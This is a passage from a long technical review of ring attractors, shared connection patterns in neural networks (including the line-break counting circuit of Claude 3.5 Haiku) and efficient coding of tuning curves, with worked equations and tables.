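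*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (2021) maps the connections in this region. It describes four classes of neuron that link the ellipsoid body and the bridge in recurrent loops, and concludes that the circuit's structure and behaviour strongly suggest a type of ring attractor. *A neuronal circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (Green, Adachi and colleagues, 2017) describes the kind of turning cells that Skaggs and colleagues had proposed 22 years earlier, with separate neurons that shift the bump clockwise and counterclockwise. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* shows how neurons that carry turning speed move the bump so that it tracks the fly in darkness.

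The fly's connection pattern is probably not a cosine. Kim and colleagues compared the cosine ring with a local model, in which excitation reaches only the nearest neighbours and inhibition is the same everywhere else. They moved the bump by stimulating one place and then another, 90° or 180° away. The longer jump takes a stronger stimulus in the cosine model, but in the flies both jumps took about the same laser power, as the local model predicts. The flies' responses to a visual bar that suddenly moved also fitted the local model better, though the cosine model could reproduce them under other assumptions about how the visual input varies. The local pattern takes three numbers to describe instead of two, so the description is still short.

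Ring attractors can also be wired in different ways. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* (Pisokas, Heinze and Webb, 2020) models the circuits of the fruit fly and the locust, which differ in their inhibition and in some of their recurrent connections. Both work as ring attractors, but the fly's responds faster to turns and the locust's tolerates more noise.

### Fine tuning and drift

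The strongest theoretical objection is that an exact ring needs exact connection strengths. A small error makes some bump positions more stable than others, so the bump drifts to the nearest stable one. Theorists long assumed that only very large networks could avoid this problem, but the fly has few groups of cells with distinct preferred directions. Noorman and colleagues found that a ring of just four cells with the cosine pattern can hold a bump at any angle, provided that J₁ has exactly the right value.

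The right value follows from a short calculation. Suppose a bump covers n active cells, and noise tilts it so that the cells on one side fire more and those on the other side less. The connections return this tilt multiplied by

J₁S/N,

where S is the sum of sin² x over the active cells, and x is a cell's angle from the middle of the active group. If the product is below 1, the tilt shrinks and the bump moves back to the middle. If it is above 1, the tilt grows and the bump moves away. If it is exactly 1, the bump stays where it is. For a ring of six with active cells at −60°, 0° and 60°, S is 1.5, so J₁ must be 4. With two or four active cells, the right values are 12 and 2.4. In general, a ring of N cells has N − 3 such values.

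At any other value in this range, a ring of six has six resting directions, 60° apart. The bump drifts to one of them whenever the animal stops turning, and slow turns fail to push it over the next barrier. The formulas of Noorman and colleagues give the size of these errors. For illustration, take τ = 0.1 seconds:

| Cells | J₁ | Farthest drift to a resting direction | Slowest turn that keeps the bump moving |
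|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | None | Any |
| 6 | 3.96 | 30° | 3° per second |
| 6 | 3 | 30° | 38° per second |
| 64 | 3.88 | 2.8° | 0.4° per second |

An error of 1% in J₁ makes the small ring miss slow turns. In the larger ring, a J₁ of 3.88 is about the worst choice between two exact values, but it causes only small errors. Noorman and colleagues show that the error in J₁ that a ring can tolerate grows in proportion to its number of cells.

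Noise makes the bump wander even in a perfectly tuned ring, because nothing pulls it back to its earlier position. The variance of its position grows in proportion to time, so a bump that typically wanders by 5° in one second will typically be off by about 27° after 30 seconds. Doubling the number of cells halves the variance.

Real flies hold the bump in place better than a badly tuned small ring should. Noorman and colleagues compared the bump's position before and after pauses in walking that lasted more than 300 milliseconds. Most changes were close to zero, and the bump showed no preference for particular directions. It is unclear whether finely tuned connections are the reason, because the bump drifted less than even their noisy model predicts. They suggest that properties of the individual neurons may also help hold it in place.

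Kakaria and de Bivort offer a different reply to the objection. Their model behaved like a ring attractor under a wide range of connection strengths, but they mainly tested whether a single bump forms, persists and follows a stimulus. A ring whose bump can rest at only six angles can do much of that too, so their result doesn't show that the bump can rest at every angle without tuning.

An animal also doesn't need an exact ring if it can correct its errors. When Seelig and Jayaraman suddenly moved a visual landmark, the bump moved to match it. The ring then only has to hold the direction between glimpses of a landmark, and drifting a few degrees may do little harm.

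### Head-direction cells in mammals

Evidence about wiring is much weaker in mammals, because their head-direction cells are spread over large areas of the brain. Visual and balance signals also pass through several structures on both sides of the brain before they reach these cells, and *Online learning for orientation estimation during translation* gives this as the reason nobody has established the full circuit diagram. The main evidence for a ring attractor in mammals is therefore the behaviour of the cells.

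Peyrache and colleagues (2015) recorded many head-direction cells in mice and found that cells with similar preferred directions still fire together during sleep, while cells with opposite ones still tend not to. The direction that the population represents wanders during sleep, but the activity stays in a single bump. Sensory signals can't explain this, just as they can't explain the ring in REM sleep.

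The overall strength of the activity can change as well as the angle. Ajabi and colleagues (2023) imaged head-direction cells in the thalamus of mice while rotating a visual landmark. The strength, which they call network gain, varied especially when the landmark conflicted with the mouse's existing sense of direction, and it predicted how quickly the represented direction realigned.

In the ring equation, the constant input c sets the gain. Doubling c doubles every firing rate but leaves the bump's position and width unchanged. A weak landmark signal of fixed strength turns a bump of half the height about twice as fast, so in this model lower gain means faster realignment. The connections can still be described briefly, but describing the bank's state now takes two numbers, the bump's position and its height, instead of one.

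Unlike classic head-direction cells, some head-direction cells fire in time with theta, a brain rhythm of several cycles per second, and the direction they represent swings from one side of the head to the other. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* (Ji, Chu and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a ring attractor in which continued activity lowers a cell's firing rate. This makes the bump unstable and pushes it about 17° to either side when the animal runs straight ahead. As a result, some cells fire only on every second cycle. The model predicts wider tuning curves for these cells. In recordings from the thalamus, the 30 cells that skipped cycles did have significantly wider curves than 76 classic head-direction cells or 77 cells that fired on every cycle.

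### Uneven cells and ambiguous curves

Real head-direction cells have very different peak rates, while every cell in the simple ring has the same one. Unequal rates alone are still compatible with an exact ring. Suppose one cell fires twice as fast as the others for the same input, but all its outgoing connections are half as strong. Its effect on the rest of the bank is then the same. A ring of 64 cells with unequal rates could be described by 64 correction factors and the two numbers of the cosine pattern, or 66 numbers instead of 4,096 separate connection strengths. The brain would still need some way to set the correction factors.

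Other irregularities are harder to fit into the two-number pattern. The pattern does not describe the random connections in the model that Duszkiewicz and colleagues built for their irregular inhibitory cells. At best, it describes the average effect that one head-direction cell has on another through all the paths between them.

Tuning curves also don't determine the circuit, even if they are perfectly regular. Wang and Zhang point out that a ring can hold two bumps on opposite sides if its connections include a cos 2d term. If the bumps move around the ring at half the speed of the head, one full turn of the head takes each bump to where the other started. Each cell then fires once per turn and has a normal, single-peaked tuning curve. Cells on opposite sides of this ring prefer the same heading, and their connections are stronger than the standard model would allow.

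The width of a tuning curve can mislead in a similar way. The formula for J₁ assumes that the bump stays centred on the animal's heading. If the bump swings from side to side, as in the model of Ji and colleagues, the tuning curve averages over the swings and becomes wider than the bump. A J₁ calculated from the curve would then be too low.

### Orientation in the visual cortex

The orientation of lines is a good test case, because two very different circuits can produce the tuning curves in V1. Hubel and Wiesel suggested a feedforward explanation, in which a cell prefers vertical lines because its inputs from the thalamus come from a vertical row of places on the retina. The cell needs no help from its neighbours. Ben-Yishai, Bar-Or and Sompolinsky (1995) proposed a recurrent explanation with the same ring as for head direction, except that angles count double because orientation repeats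 after 180°:

W(d) = J₀ + J₁ cos 2d.

In their model, the input from the thalamus need only be weakly tuned. It determines where on the ring the bump forms, and the connections within the cortex make the bump narrow.

A J₁ of 4 gives a half-width of 22.5° at 71% of the peak, close to the median of 23.5° that Ringach and colleagues measured in monkeys. A feedforward cell with a suitable threshold can have the same width, so this match isn't evidence for the ring.

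The effect of contrast is more informative. Suppose a feedforward cell receives an input of C(1 + cos 2x)/2, where C is the contrast and x is the angle from the preferred orientation, and fires when this input exceeds 1. It responds to orientations up to 35° from the preferred one at C = 1.5, and up to 60° at C = 4. In the ring model, the width of the bump depends only on J₁, so contrast changes its height but not its width. In recordings from cats, higher contrast makes tuning curves taller but hardly wider, as the ring model predicts.

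Supporters of the feedforward explanation answer that the voltage of these neurons fluctuates enough to blur the threshold, as Anderson and colleagues (2000) found. A weak input sometimes triggers a spike, so the firing rate rises gradually, roughly as a power n of the input. If the input is C·g(x), the rate is proportional to Cⁿ·g(x)ⁿ, so contrast again changes only the height, even without connections between the cells.

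Ferster, Chung and Wheat (1996) tested the inputs more directly by cooling the visual cortex of cats until its neurons almost stopped firing, then measuring the input that still reached single cells from the thalamus. The input's orientation tuning was about as sharp as before cooling. In these cells, the feedforward input was therefore already tuned, and recurrent connections were not needed to narrow the tuning.

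The connections within V1 may still matter, because a ring can amplify its input without holding a bump on its own. If J₁ is below 2 and all cells are active, the ring multiplies the tuned part of its input by

1 / (1 − J₁/2).

For J₁ = 1.5 the factor is four. The response also fades four times more slowly when the input ends, but if the cells have a time constant of 10 milliseconds, the response's time constant is still only 40 milliseconds. Kenet and colleagues (2003) found signs of such connections in anaesthetised cats, where the activity of the cortex sometimes resembled its response to a particular orientation even without visual input. V1 is probably best described as a bank that amplifies tuned input, and the constant-plus-cosine pattern could summarize its connections even though V1 is not a ring attractor.

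### Four tests

Tuning curves cannot separate a ring attractor from a bank that gets its tuning from outside, but four other kinds of evidence can help.

| Test | Ring attractor | Bank driven from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the input | The bump stays or drifts slowly | The bump soon disappears |
| Push the activity | The shape recovers, but a new position remains | The activity returns to the value of the input |
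| Change the animal's state | Cells keep their relations | Relations can change with the input |
| Compare connections with preferred values | Strength follows the difference | No such rule is necessary |

A persistent bump is convincing evidence of a ring attractor only if nothing else could maintain it. *Coordination through Inhibition* notes that a localized input is enough to create a bump in the fly's ellipsoid body, whereas a bump that outlasts the visual cue requires recurrent excitation and inhibition in an attractor model. Single neurons can also keep firing on their own for some time, but Kim and colleagues argue that this does not explain the bump in flies, because activity that each neuron maintained separately would not drift smoothly to neighbouring neurons.

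The push should take place without other cues, because a visible landmark can pull the bump back to its old position even in a true ring attractor. Kim and colleagues therefore observed the bump's drift in darkness. The direction of the push also matters, because a ring attractor removes a second bump or an unusual shape but keeps a change of angle. In a bank with an outside source, the source restores the old angle.

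A bank that receives its activity from a ring attractor elsewhere can pass the tests for persistence and fixed relations. The postsubiculum, for example, gets its heading signal from the thalamus, so the fixed relations between its cells during sleep may come from there too. Those relations show that the brain contains a ring attractor somewhere, but not that these cells form it. Showing that requires perturbing the cells directly and finding that the state of the whole network moves, as it did in the fly.

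Matching wiring is the hardest evidence to get in a mammal but the easiest in an artificial network, because every weight is available. The comparison has to include indirect paths, since the fly's compass neurons influence each other largely through loops with other cells. The overall strength of the connections matters as much as their pattern. Rings with J₁ = 1.5 and J₁ = 4 follow the same cosine, but only the second can hold a bump of activity after the input ends.

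## Shared connection patterns in artificial networks

In a ring attractor, the strength of the connection between two cells depends on the difference between their preferred values. This rule summarizes the wiring, and the connections that follow it also sustain the bump of activity by feeding the cells' activity back to them. An artificial network can follow a similar rule without this feedback. Researchers have found approximate versions of the rule in an image classifier and in the line-breaking circuit of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

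### Why a single pass has no attractor

A transformer processes text in one pass from the first layer to the last, and no layer receives its own output as input. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, but a head can use only the outputs of lower layers.

Claude must compute each token's character count afresh from the last line break and the tokens since then. If it instead added each token's length to the previous token's count, the previous count would have to be ready one layer earlier, the one before that two layers earlier, and so on. A line of 150 characters has about 33 tokens, so this method would need about 33 layers, but a linear probe can read Claude's count accurately after the second layer.

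When the model writes, it adds each new token to the text and runs again. A misplaced line break can affect later predictions, because the model infers the line width from earlier lines. But only the token returns as input, so a bump of activity has no loop through which to sustain itself.

This changes what the four tests for a ring attractor can show. The test for persistence doesn't apply, because there are no activations without the text. The test that pushes the activity applies in part. Researchers can't check whether a new position lasts, but they can push an activation off the curve and see whether later layers bring it back. Changing the animal's state roughly corresponds to switching from prose to computer code. If the features kept their relations, the family would be stable across kinds of text, but this would not reveal an attractor, because text drives the network in both cases.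 Only the test that compares connections with preferred values applies in full.

### Rotated weights in an image network

In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that many neurons in InceptionV1, a feedforward image classifier, are rotated, rescaled, mirrored or recoloured copies of one another. They call this equivariance, because transforming the image has the same effect as swapping the neurons. For example, rotating the image by 36° shifts the pattern of activity across the ten curve detectors by one detector.

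The weights between such families approximately follow the rule

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

where W(a → b) is the weight pattern from neuron a to neuron b in a later layer, and T replaces each neuron with its transformed copy. For rotations, the spatial pattern of the weights turns as well.

The closest match to a ring is a group of neurons that detect colours. Neurons in the earlier layer excite those in the later layer that detect the same hue, inhibit those that detect slightly different hues, and have almost no effect on those that detect very different hues. Connection strength therefore depends on distance around the colour wheel, although the connections run from one layer to the next instead of back to the same neurons.

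Curve detectors follow a similar pattern. Olah and colleagues show four of them, 90° apart. The earlier detector with the same orientation excites each one, and the earlier detector with the opposite orientation inhibits it. Olah and colleagues chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so the example illustrates the rule but is a weak test of it. Rotations by other angles can't be exact, because only quarter turns map a square grid of pixels onto itself.

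Ten earlier and ten later detectors have 100 weight patterns between them. If the rule held exactly, only ten of these would be distinct, one for each difference in orientation. Olah and colleagues compare this to finding the same function copied throughout a computer program, which a reader needs to understand only once. They also warn that a neuron's connections may differ slightly from those of others in its family, and that some families are incomplete. The extra curve features that Gorton found fill some of these gaps.

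Olah and colleagues also trained a network that had to follow the rule exactly. Half of its neurons came in 16 rotated copies, and the other half had to respond equally to every orientation. The network developed curve detectors and several other families that resemble those in InceptionV1. Its accuracy was very poor, which they attribute to a lack of tuning. The experiment shows that these families can form under the rule, but it doesn't show that a network can follow the rule without losing accuracy.

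How regular a network becomes depends partly on its design and training. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) measured whether features shift along with the image. Convolution, smaller models and training on altered copies of the images all increased this regularity. The effect of model size fits the idea that shared templates save capacity, although the result concerns shifts and may not apply to rotations.

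Rebuilding the curve detectors provides the strongest evidence that the rule explains them. The circuit that produces them has about 50,000 parameters. Its early layers detect edges, later layers combine these into lines and rough curves, and the curve detectors combine those. At each step, a neuron has positive weights for simpler shapes that lie along the curve it detects, and each orientation uses a rotated version of the same template.

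In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used these ideas to set the weights of a small network by hand, without training it. When shown artificial curves across a range of radii and orientations, the handmade neurons responded approximately like the originals. However, they were less robust to colours and textures. A few templates can therefore replace the weights that matter for a curve's shape, but they don't reproduce everything that the 50,000 parameters do.

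### How attention heads build the count

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku depends on a different kind of shared rule. An attention head gives a weight to the current token and each earlier one, and these weights add up to 1. It then adds the weighted sum of vectors from those tokens to the residual stream.

Gurnee and colleagues explain with a simplified model how such a head could count. Suppose each token since the line break gets a small weight α and the line break gets the rest. If token j adds its length ℓ_j along a direction v, and the line break adds nothing, the head's output is

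Σ_j α ℓ_j v = αCv,

where C is the character count. With α = 0.05, this works for up to 20 tokens, after which the line break has no weight left to give away.

The output of this model lies on a straight line, so it needs a wide range of activity, like a single unit whose activity grows with the value. Claude instead uses several heads that cover different parts of the line. At first, a head attends only to the last line break. After s tokens, it begins to spread its attention over recent tokens, up to r of them. Tokens are typically about four characters long, so the head's estimate of the character count is about 4s while it attends only to the line break and 4(s + r) once it no longer attends to it. The head also adjusts this estimate for long and short tokens.

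One head in the first layer attends to the line break for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. The formula gives a count of about 16 at the start and 32 to 48 later, while the head in the model favours counts of 5 to 20 at the start and about 40 later. If the tokens it covers are shorter than four characters, it favours 10 to 35 instead.

Each first-layer head's output is still nearly a straight line, but the heads write in different directions, and their outputs change at different points in the text line. As the count rises, the sum of these outputs moves first in one direction and then in another, which produces the curve. The five most important heads in this layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Eleven heads from the first two layers raise this to 0.97, because the second-layer heads refine the first layer's estimate.

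One rule with two main settings per head, s and r, therefore summarizes how the heads behave, though it omits some details. Most of the heads also attend more to long tokens, and their adjustments for token length differ. The analysis leaves out the layers' other components, whose effect on the count is about a quarter as large as the heads' effect.

Gurnee and colleagues used their understanding of the heads to make the model miscount. Some of the heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in lists of changes to computer code. Inserting these characters into the "aluminum" passage without changing the line's length disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. The researchers then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, but a few, mostly from code, lowered it a lot. Pairs that drew more attention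 away from the usual tokens tended to lower it more, as one would expect if the model counts the way the researchers describe.

### Lining up the count with the width

To predict a line break, the model also needs the line width, which it stores at the line-break tokens. Heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the current count. A head calculates a score for the current token and each earlier one:

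score = (xW_Q) · (yW_K),

where x and y are the activations at the current and the earlier token, and W_Q and W_K are two of the head's weight matrices. Higher scores give more attention.

If the model stored each quantity as a length along one direction, the score would be proportional to the product of the count and the width. A count of 42 and a width of 50 would give 2,100, and a count of 20 and a width of 100 would give 2,000. The scores would be nearly equal, even though the first line has 8 characters left and the second has 80.

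On a curve, the head can use rotation instead. Suppose counts and widths lie on the same circle at 2° per character. A count of 42 is then at 84° and a width of 50 at 100°. If the head rotates every count by 16°, these two point in the same direction, as does any other count that is eight characters below its width. For a count i and a width k, the score is proportional to

cos(2° · (k − i − 8)).

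This works for every line width, but the peak is broad. A curve in six dimensions can add faster waves to make it sharper:

S(d) = Σ_m a_m cos(ω_m(d − δ)),

where d = k − i is the space left, δ is the head's offset, and a_m and ω_m are the height and frequency of wave m. This has the same form as the connection pattern of a ring, except that the peak is shifted by δ.

Gurnee and colleagues tested for this rotation by training a probe for each count and each width. In the residual stream, the probes for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but their cosine similarity is still only about 0.25. After the probes pass through the weights of a boundary head, each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the similarity rises to almost 1. A random head from the same layer shows almost no pattern, so passing the probes through just any head does not produce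 the alignment.

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors, so it can't show how strongly the head attends. The researchers so also measured attention on text, and each head's preferred distance from the end of the line agreed with the distance inferred from its weights. Ringing in the curves also raises the scores of some wrong pairs. This does little harm because attention weights grow exponentially with the score. If a wrong pair scores 5 points lower than the right one, it gets less than 1% as much attention.

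Boundary heads usually come in sets of about three, each with a different offset. One head is not enough to distinguish every distance from the end of the line, because its output can be nearly the same at two of them. Each head's output lies close to a straight line, but the sum of the outputs traces a curve on which each distance has a separate point.

Two dimensions account for 92% of the variation along this curve. Gurnee and colleagues repeated their removal and replacement experiments on these dimensions and got much the same results as for the character count. Removing the dimensions mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks, and replacing the number of remaining characters changed the model's prediction in the "aluminum" passage.

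### The decision to break the line

The model then has to compare the space left with the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the layers, the average activations for these two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions. Gurnee and colleagues show that this makes it simple to decide whether the next word fits.

If the model represented the word's length and the number of characters left along the same direction and added them, a ten-character word with five characters left would give the same sum as a five-character word with ten left, although only the second fits. With perpendicular directions, the two cases are different points on a plane. The word is too long on one side of the line where the two quantities are equal, so a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to determine whether it fits.

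On real text, the boundary derived from the averages has an AUC of 0.91. Given one random token that precedes a line break and one that precedes an ordinary token, it ranks the first as more likely to precede a break 91% of the time. Some errors arise because the model sometimes mispredicts the next word.

The boundary is probably only part of the mechanism, because it doesn't explain how the model handles words made of several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model adds up the probabilities of all the words that are too long to fit and assigns the total to the line break. They compared its predictions with those for the same passage without line breaks and found no sign of this.

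### The complexity tax

The savings from a shared rule are easiest to estimate for one boundary head. The following numbers are illustrative and based on the assumption that widths, like counts, lie on a curve in six dimensions and have ten features.

| Description of how one head compares counts with widths | Numbers |
|---|---|
| A score for each of 150 × 150 pairs | 22,500 |
| Two curves of 150 points in six dimensions, and a 6 × 6 map between them | 1,836 |
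| Ten features for each variable, with a weight for each pair | 160 |
| Three waves and one offset | 7 |

The map takes 36 numbers, and the curves take the other 1,800. Several heads can share the same curves, so three heads would need 1,908 numbers instead of 67,500. The feature row includes three numbers for each tuning curve and 100 for the pairs. None of the rows includes the directions of the curves or features in the residual stream, and each direction takes several thousand numbers.

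The last row is the closest equivalent of the ring's two-number pattern, but it is only approximate. Waves of fixed frequency would make the curve equally sharp at every count, whereas Claude's curve becomes less sharp as lines get longer. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues found that waves explain at most 10% less of the variation than the same number of principal components. Many other twisting curves cannot be described this way, because no linear map can move every point along the curve. A low-dimensional curve therefore does not guarantee a short rule.

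The feature catalogue takes fewer numbers than a point-by-point list of the two curves, but it grows quickly when an SAE splits the features further. With 30 features for each variable, it would need 1,080 numbers. The number of entries also doesn't fully capture what Gurnee and colleagues mean by a complexity tax. The seven-number formula makes it obvious that the head can work for any line width, while someone reading a table of 100 weights would first have to notice the pattern.

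They first tried to understand the circuit with probes and interventions alone and made little progress, because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they did not distinguish the line width from the character count, and they didn't expect the model to store the width only at line breaks. They found the right variables through the features, so they don't conclude that researchers should skip the features. They describe their result as "an existence proof more than a general recipe" and call for methods that find simpler structures automatically.

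The short description also covers only part of the circuit. For the steps that depend on meaning, such as predicting the word "aluminum", the researchers relied entirely on features. They also did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width. Curves are one way to reduce the complexity tax, but the researchers suggest that other cases may need hierarchies of features or larger patterns in the weights.

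### Networks trained to integrate motion

A recurrent network does feed its activity back into itself, so it can contain a true attractor. At each time step, it calculates its new activity from its previous activity and a new input:

h_{t+1} = φ(Wh_t + Uu_t),

where h_t is the activity, u_t is the input, W and U are learned weights, and φ is a simple function such as ReLU. All four tests for a ring attractor apply to such a network.

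Cueva and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks to track head direction from turning speed, without building a ring into the connections. After training, some units resembled the fly's compass neurons, and others resembled the neurons that shift the bump of activity when the fly turns. The learned connections also resembled those of the fly's circuit. Training on a task can therefore produce both a bank of tuned units and the connection pattern that supports it.

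Sorscher and colleagues (2019) studied networks that had to track position in two dimensions and report it through the activity of simulated place cells. Many units developed the triangular firing pattern of grid cells. Their proposed explanation starts from the principal components of the place cells' smooth activity, which are waves. If units can't have negative activity, the best solutions combine three waves at 60° to one another, which produces a triangular grid.

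Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) questioned how much such results reveal about the brain. They trained many networks with different settings and found that most learned to track position without developing grid cells. Grid cells appeared only with particular settings, especially for the tuning curves of the simulated place cells, and those settings also influenced the spacing of the grid. Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory predicts which settings produce grid cells. Both sides therefore accept that learning to track position is not enough by itself to produce them.

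This criticism applies less directly to Claude's character count, because nobody gave the model a target pattern for it. The curve developed during training because it helped the model predict text. Its shape may still depend on design choices, such as how the model splits text into tokens. Researchers could test this by training small language models with different designs, since even a model with 70 million parameters learns to predict line breaks.

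## Efficient coding and the spacing of tuning curves

The tuning curves of number neurons in monkeys and of character-count features in Claude both get wider at higher values. One possible explanation is efficient coding, the theory that a system with limited resources carries the most information when it devotes more of them to common values, so rare values get fewer and wider curves. The theory could also shorten the description of a bank, because researchers could predict the spacing and widths of its curves from how often each value occurs, which they can measure without looking at the bank.

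### One neuron with a limited range

In *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, Laughlin (1981) applied the idea to single neurons in the fly's eye that respond to contrast. Such a neuron has a limited response range, and noise blurs small differences within it. Suppose the neuron has ten distinguishable levels of response. Its response carries 3.3 bits if all ten levels are equally common, but only 0.8 bits if one occurs 90% of the time and the others share the rest equally. The neuron therefore carries the most information when each level covers a tenth of the contrasts that the fly encounters, so the levels should be narrow where contrasts are common and wide where they are rare.

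With many levels, the best response to a contrast is proportional to the share of contrasts below it. Laughlin found that the neurons' response curve is close to this cumulative distribution for natural scenes. Von der Twer (2001) describes this solution as slicing the range of inputs, and gives colour as another example. Natural colours cluster around white, so the slices should be thinnest there.

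### Stretching a bank of curves

*Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations* (Ganguli and Simoncelli, 2014) extended this reasoning to a whole bank of tuning curves. The model starts with N identical bell-shaped curves, centred at the integers from 1 to N along an axis. The curves overlap enough that their sum is about the same everywhere. The bank's Fisher information, which measures how sharply the responses distinguish nearby values, is also about the same everywhere.

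Now imagine that the axis is a rubber band, and stretch some parts of it and compress others. A steadily rising function D(s) gives the position on the original axis that corresponds to the value s. Unit n then has the tuning curve

f_n(s) = g · h(D(s) − n),

where h is the original curve and g is the height of its peak. The unit's preferred value is the s for which D(s) = n. The slope of D, written d(s), is the density of the bank, or the number of curves per unit of s. Where the density doubles, each curve is half as wide, so neighbouring curves always overlap by the same proportion.

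For independent Poisson neurons, each unit contributes its squared slope divided by its rate. Stretching multiplies the slope by d, and the height multiplies both slope and rate by g. The information is therefore proportional to d²g²/g, or

J(s) ∝ d(s)² g(s).

The bank has two limits. It has N units, so the density must add up to N over the whole range. Its average firing rate is R, which limits the peak heights at values that occur often. If p(s) is the frequency of the value s, the model looks for the density and height that maximize

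∫ p(s) ln(d(s)² g(s)) ds.

The logarithm appears because each halving of the typical error adds one bit of information, whether the error falls from 8° to 4° or from 2° to 1°.

Suppose we move a little density from one value to another. The benefit of extra density at s is 2p(s)/d(s). If it were larger at one value than at another, moving density there would improve the bank, so at the best solution it must be the same everywhere. This gives

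d(s) = N p(s).

A similar argument applies to the height. Raising g slightly at s has a benefit of p(s)/g(s) and adds spikes in proportion to p(s), so the benefit per spike is 1/g(s). This is equal everywhere only if all the peaks have the same height, g = R.

The density of tuning curves is thus proportional to p(s), the frequency with which the value s occurs. Their width is proportional to 1/p(s), and the Fisher information is proportional to p(s)². The smallest difference that the population can reliably detect is therefore proportional to 1/p(s). Each unit covers about the same share of the values that occur, and all units have the same average firing rate.

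These rules depend on what the bank is optimized for. In a 2012 version of the model, *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, Ganguli and Simoncelli also minimized the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so minimizing this average shifts some resources from common values to rare ones.

| Property of the bank | Most information | Smallest average squared error |
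|---|---|---|
| Density | p | p^(1/2) |
| Width | p^(−1) | p^(−1/2) |
| Peak height | Constant | p^(−1/2) |
| Fisher information | p² | p^(1/2) |
| Smallest detectable difference | p^(−1) | p^(−1/4) |

If one value is 16 times as common as another, the first objective gives the more common value 16 times the density of units and a threshold 16 times as fine. The second gives it four times the density, with peaks a quarter as high and a threshold only twice as fine.

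If the bank consists of units that rise steadily to a maximum instead of bell-shaped curves, the density that carries the most information is again Np(s). These units keep firing at all higher values, however, so those that start to rise at lower values use more spikes and should have lower peaks.

The strongest assumption is the stretching, which forces width and density to change together. Ganguli and Simoncelli acknowledge that without it the problem has no unique solution. Fisher information is also a poor guide when there are few neurons or little time. *Optimal decoding of dynamic stimuli encoded by heterogeneous populations of spiking neurons* (2019) describes a case with a narrow range of likely values, where the best population is centred away from the most common ones. It names both assumptions as possible reasons for the discrepancy.

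Researchers also have some freedom in choosing the objective. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* states that a neuron should devote its range to values that are frequent or important for behaviour, and *Bayesian efficient coding* allows many other measures of success. If researchers choose the objective after seeing the tuning curves, a good fit is weak evidence for the theory.

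### Seven units from 1 to 128

Suppose a quantity ranges from 1 to 128 and the frequency of each value s is proportional to 1/s. The total frequency between two values then depends only on their ratio, so the range from 1 to 2 is as common as the range from 64 to 128. The full range contains seven such doublings. Seven units carry the most information when each covers a seventh of the occurrences, so each unit covers one doubling.

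| Unit | Range for most information | Range for smallest average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 1–6 |
| 2 | 2–4 | 6–16 |
| 3 | 4–8 | 16–29 |
| 4 | 8–16 | 29–48 |
| 5 | 16–32 | 48–70 |
| 6 | 32–64 | 70–97 |
| 7 | 64–128 | 97–128 |

(The ranges mark where one unit's share ends and the next begins. The tuning curves themselves overlap.)

In the second column, D(s) is the base-2 logarithm of s, apart from a constant. All seven curves are identical on a logarithmic scale, as Nieder and Miller found for number neurons. Each centre is also a fixed multiple of the one before, so four numbers are enough to describe the bank.

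The smallest detectable difference is proportional to 1/p(s), and therefore to s itself. If a system can barely tell 10 from 11, it can barely tell 100 from 110. This is Weber's law, which psychologists have found for many human judgements. The constant ratio, here 10%, is the Weber fraction. Doubling the number of units halves the Weber fraction, while doubling the number of spikes reduces it by a factor of 1.4.

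The thresholds in the last column do not follow Weber's law. They grow with the fourth root of s, so the threshold at 128 is only about 3.4 times the threshold at 1. Whether Weber's law holds therefore depends on the objective as well as the frequencies.

### Evidence from brains and behaviour

Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, tested the theory on three visual quantities (orientation, fineness of pattern and speed) and two auditory ones (pitch and the rate of loudness changes). For four of the five, they used large collections of photographs and sounds to estimate how often different values occur. From these estimates they predicted the tuning of neurons in cats and monkeys and the thresholds of human observers, with one free scale factor for each curve.

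In the four data sets with tuning widths, the predictions explain 40% to 69% of the variation. A formula with two extra parameters does little better. The neurons' peak rates do not vary systematically with their preferred values, which matches the theory's prediction for a code that maximizes information. The predictions for a code that maximizes discrimination instead fit far less well.

The agreement is impressive for such a simple model, but some of the tests are weak. The neurons and the thresholds come from different species. How often each speed occurs in nature is hard to measure, so Ganguli and Simoncelli inferred it from human thresholds, which means those thresholds can't also test the model. They also warn that electrodes may sample neurons unevenly, which makes density harder to check than width.

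Vertical and horizontal edges are the most common in photographs, so efficient coding predicts that more neurons prefer them and that these neurons have narrower tuning. The main orientation data set has only 79 cells and no tuning widths, and the evidence for an uneven spread of preferred orientations in macaque V1 is conflicting. Human behaviour provides better support. Girshick, Landy and Simoncelli (2011) asked people to compare the orientations of patterns with different amounts of noise and inferred from their errors which orientations they expected. These expectations peaked at vertical and horizontal, as the frequencies in photographs do, and people also discriminated best around those orientations.

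Efficient coding can also explain a surprising kind of error. A Bayesian observer should shift uncertain estimates towards common values, yet people sometimes judge an orientation near vertical to be further from vertical than it is. Wei and Stocker (2015) explain both kinds of error by combining efficient coding with Bayesian inference. In the notation that Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, use for a related problem, the average error far from any boundary is approximately

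bias(s) = d/ds(1/J) + (1/J) · d/ds(ln p).

The first term pushes estimates away from the values that the bank represents most precisely. A noisy response is compatible with a wider range of values on the less precise side, so the average of those values lies further in that direction. The second term is the familiar pull towards common values.

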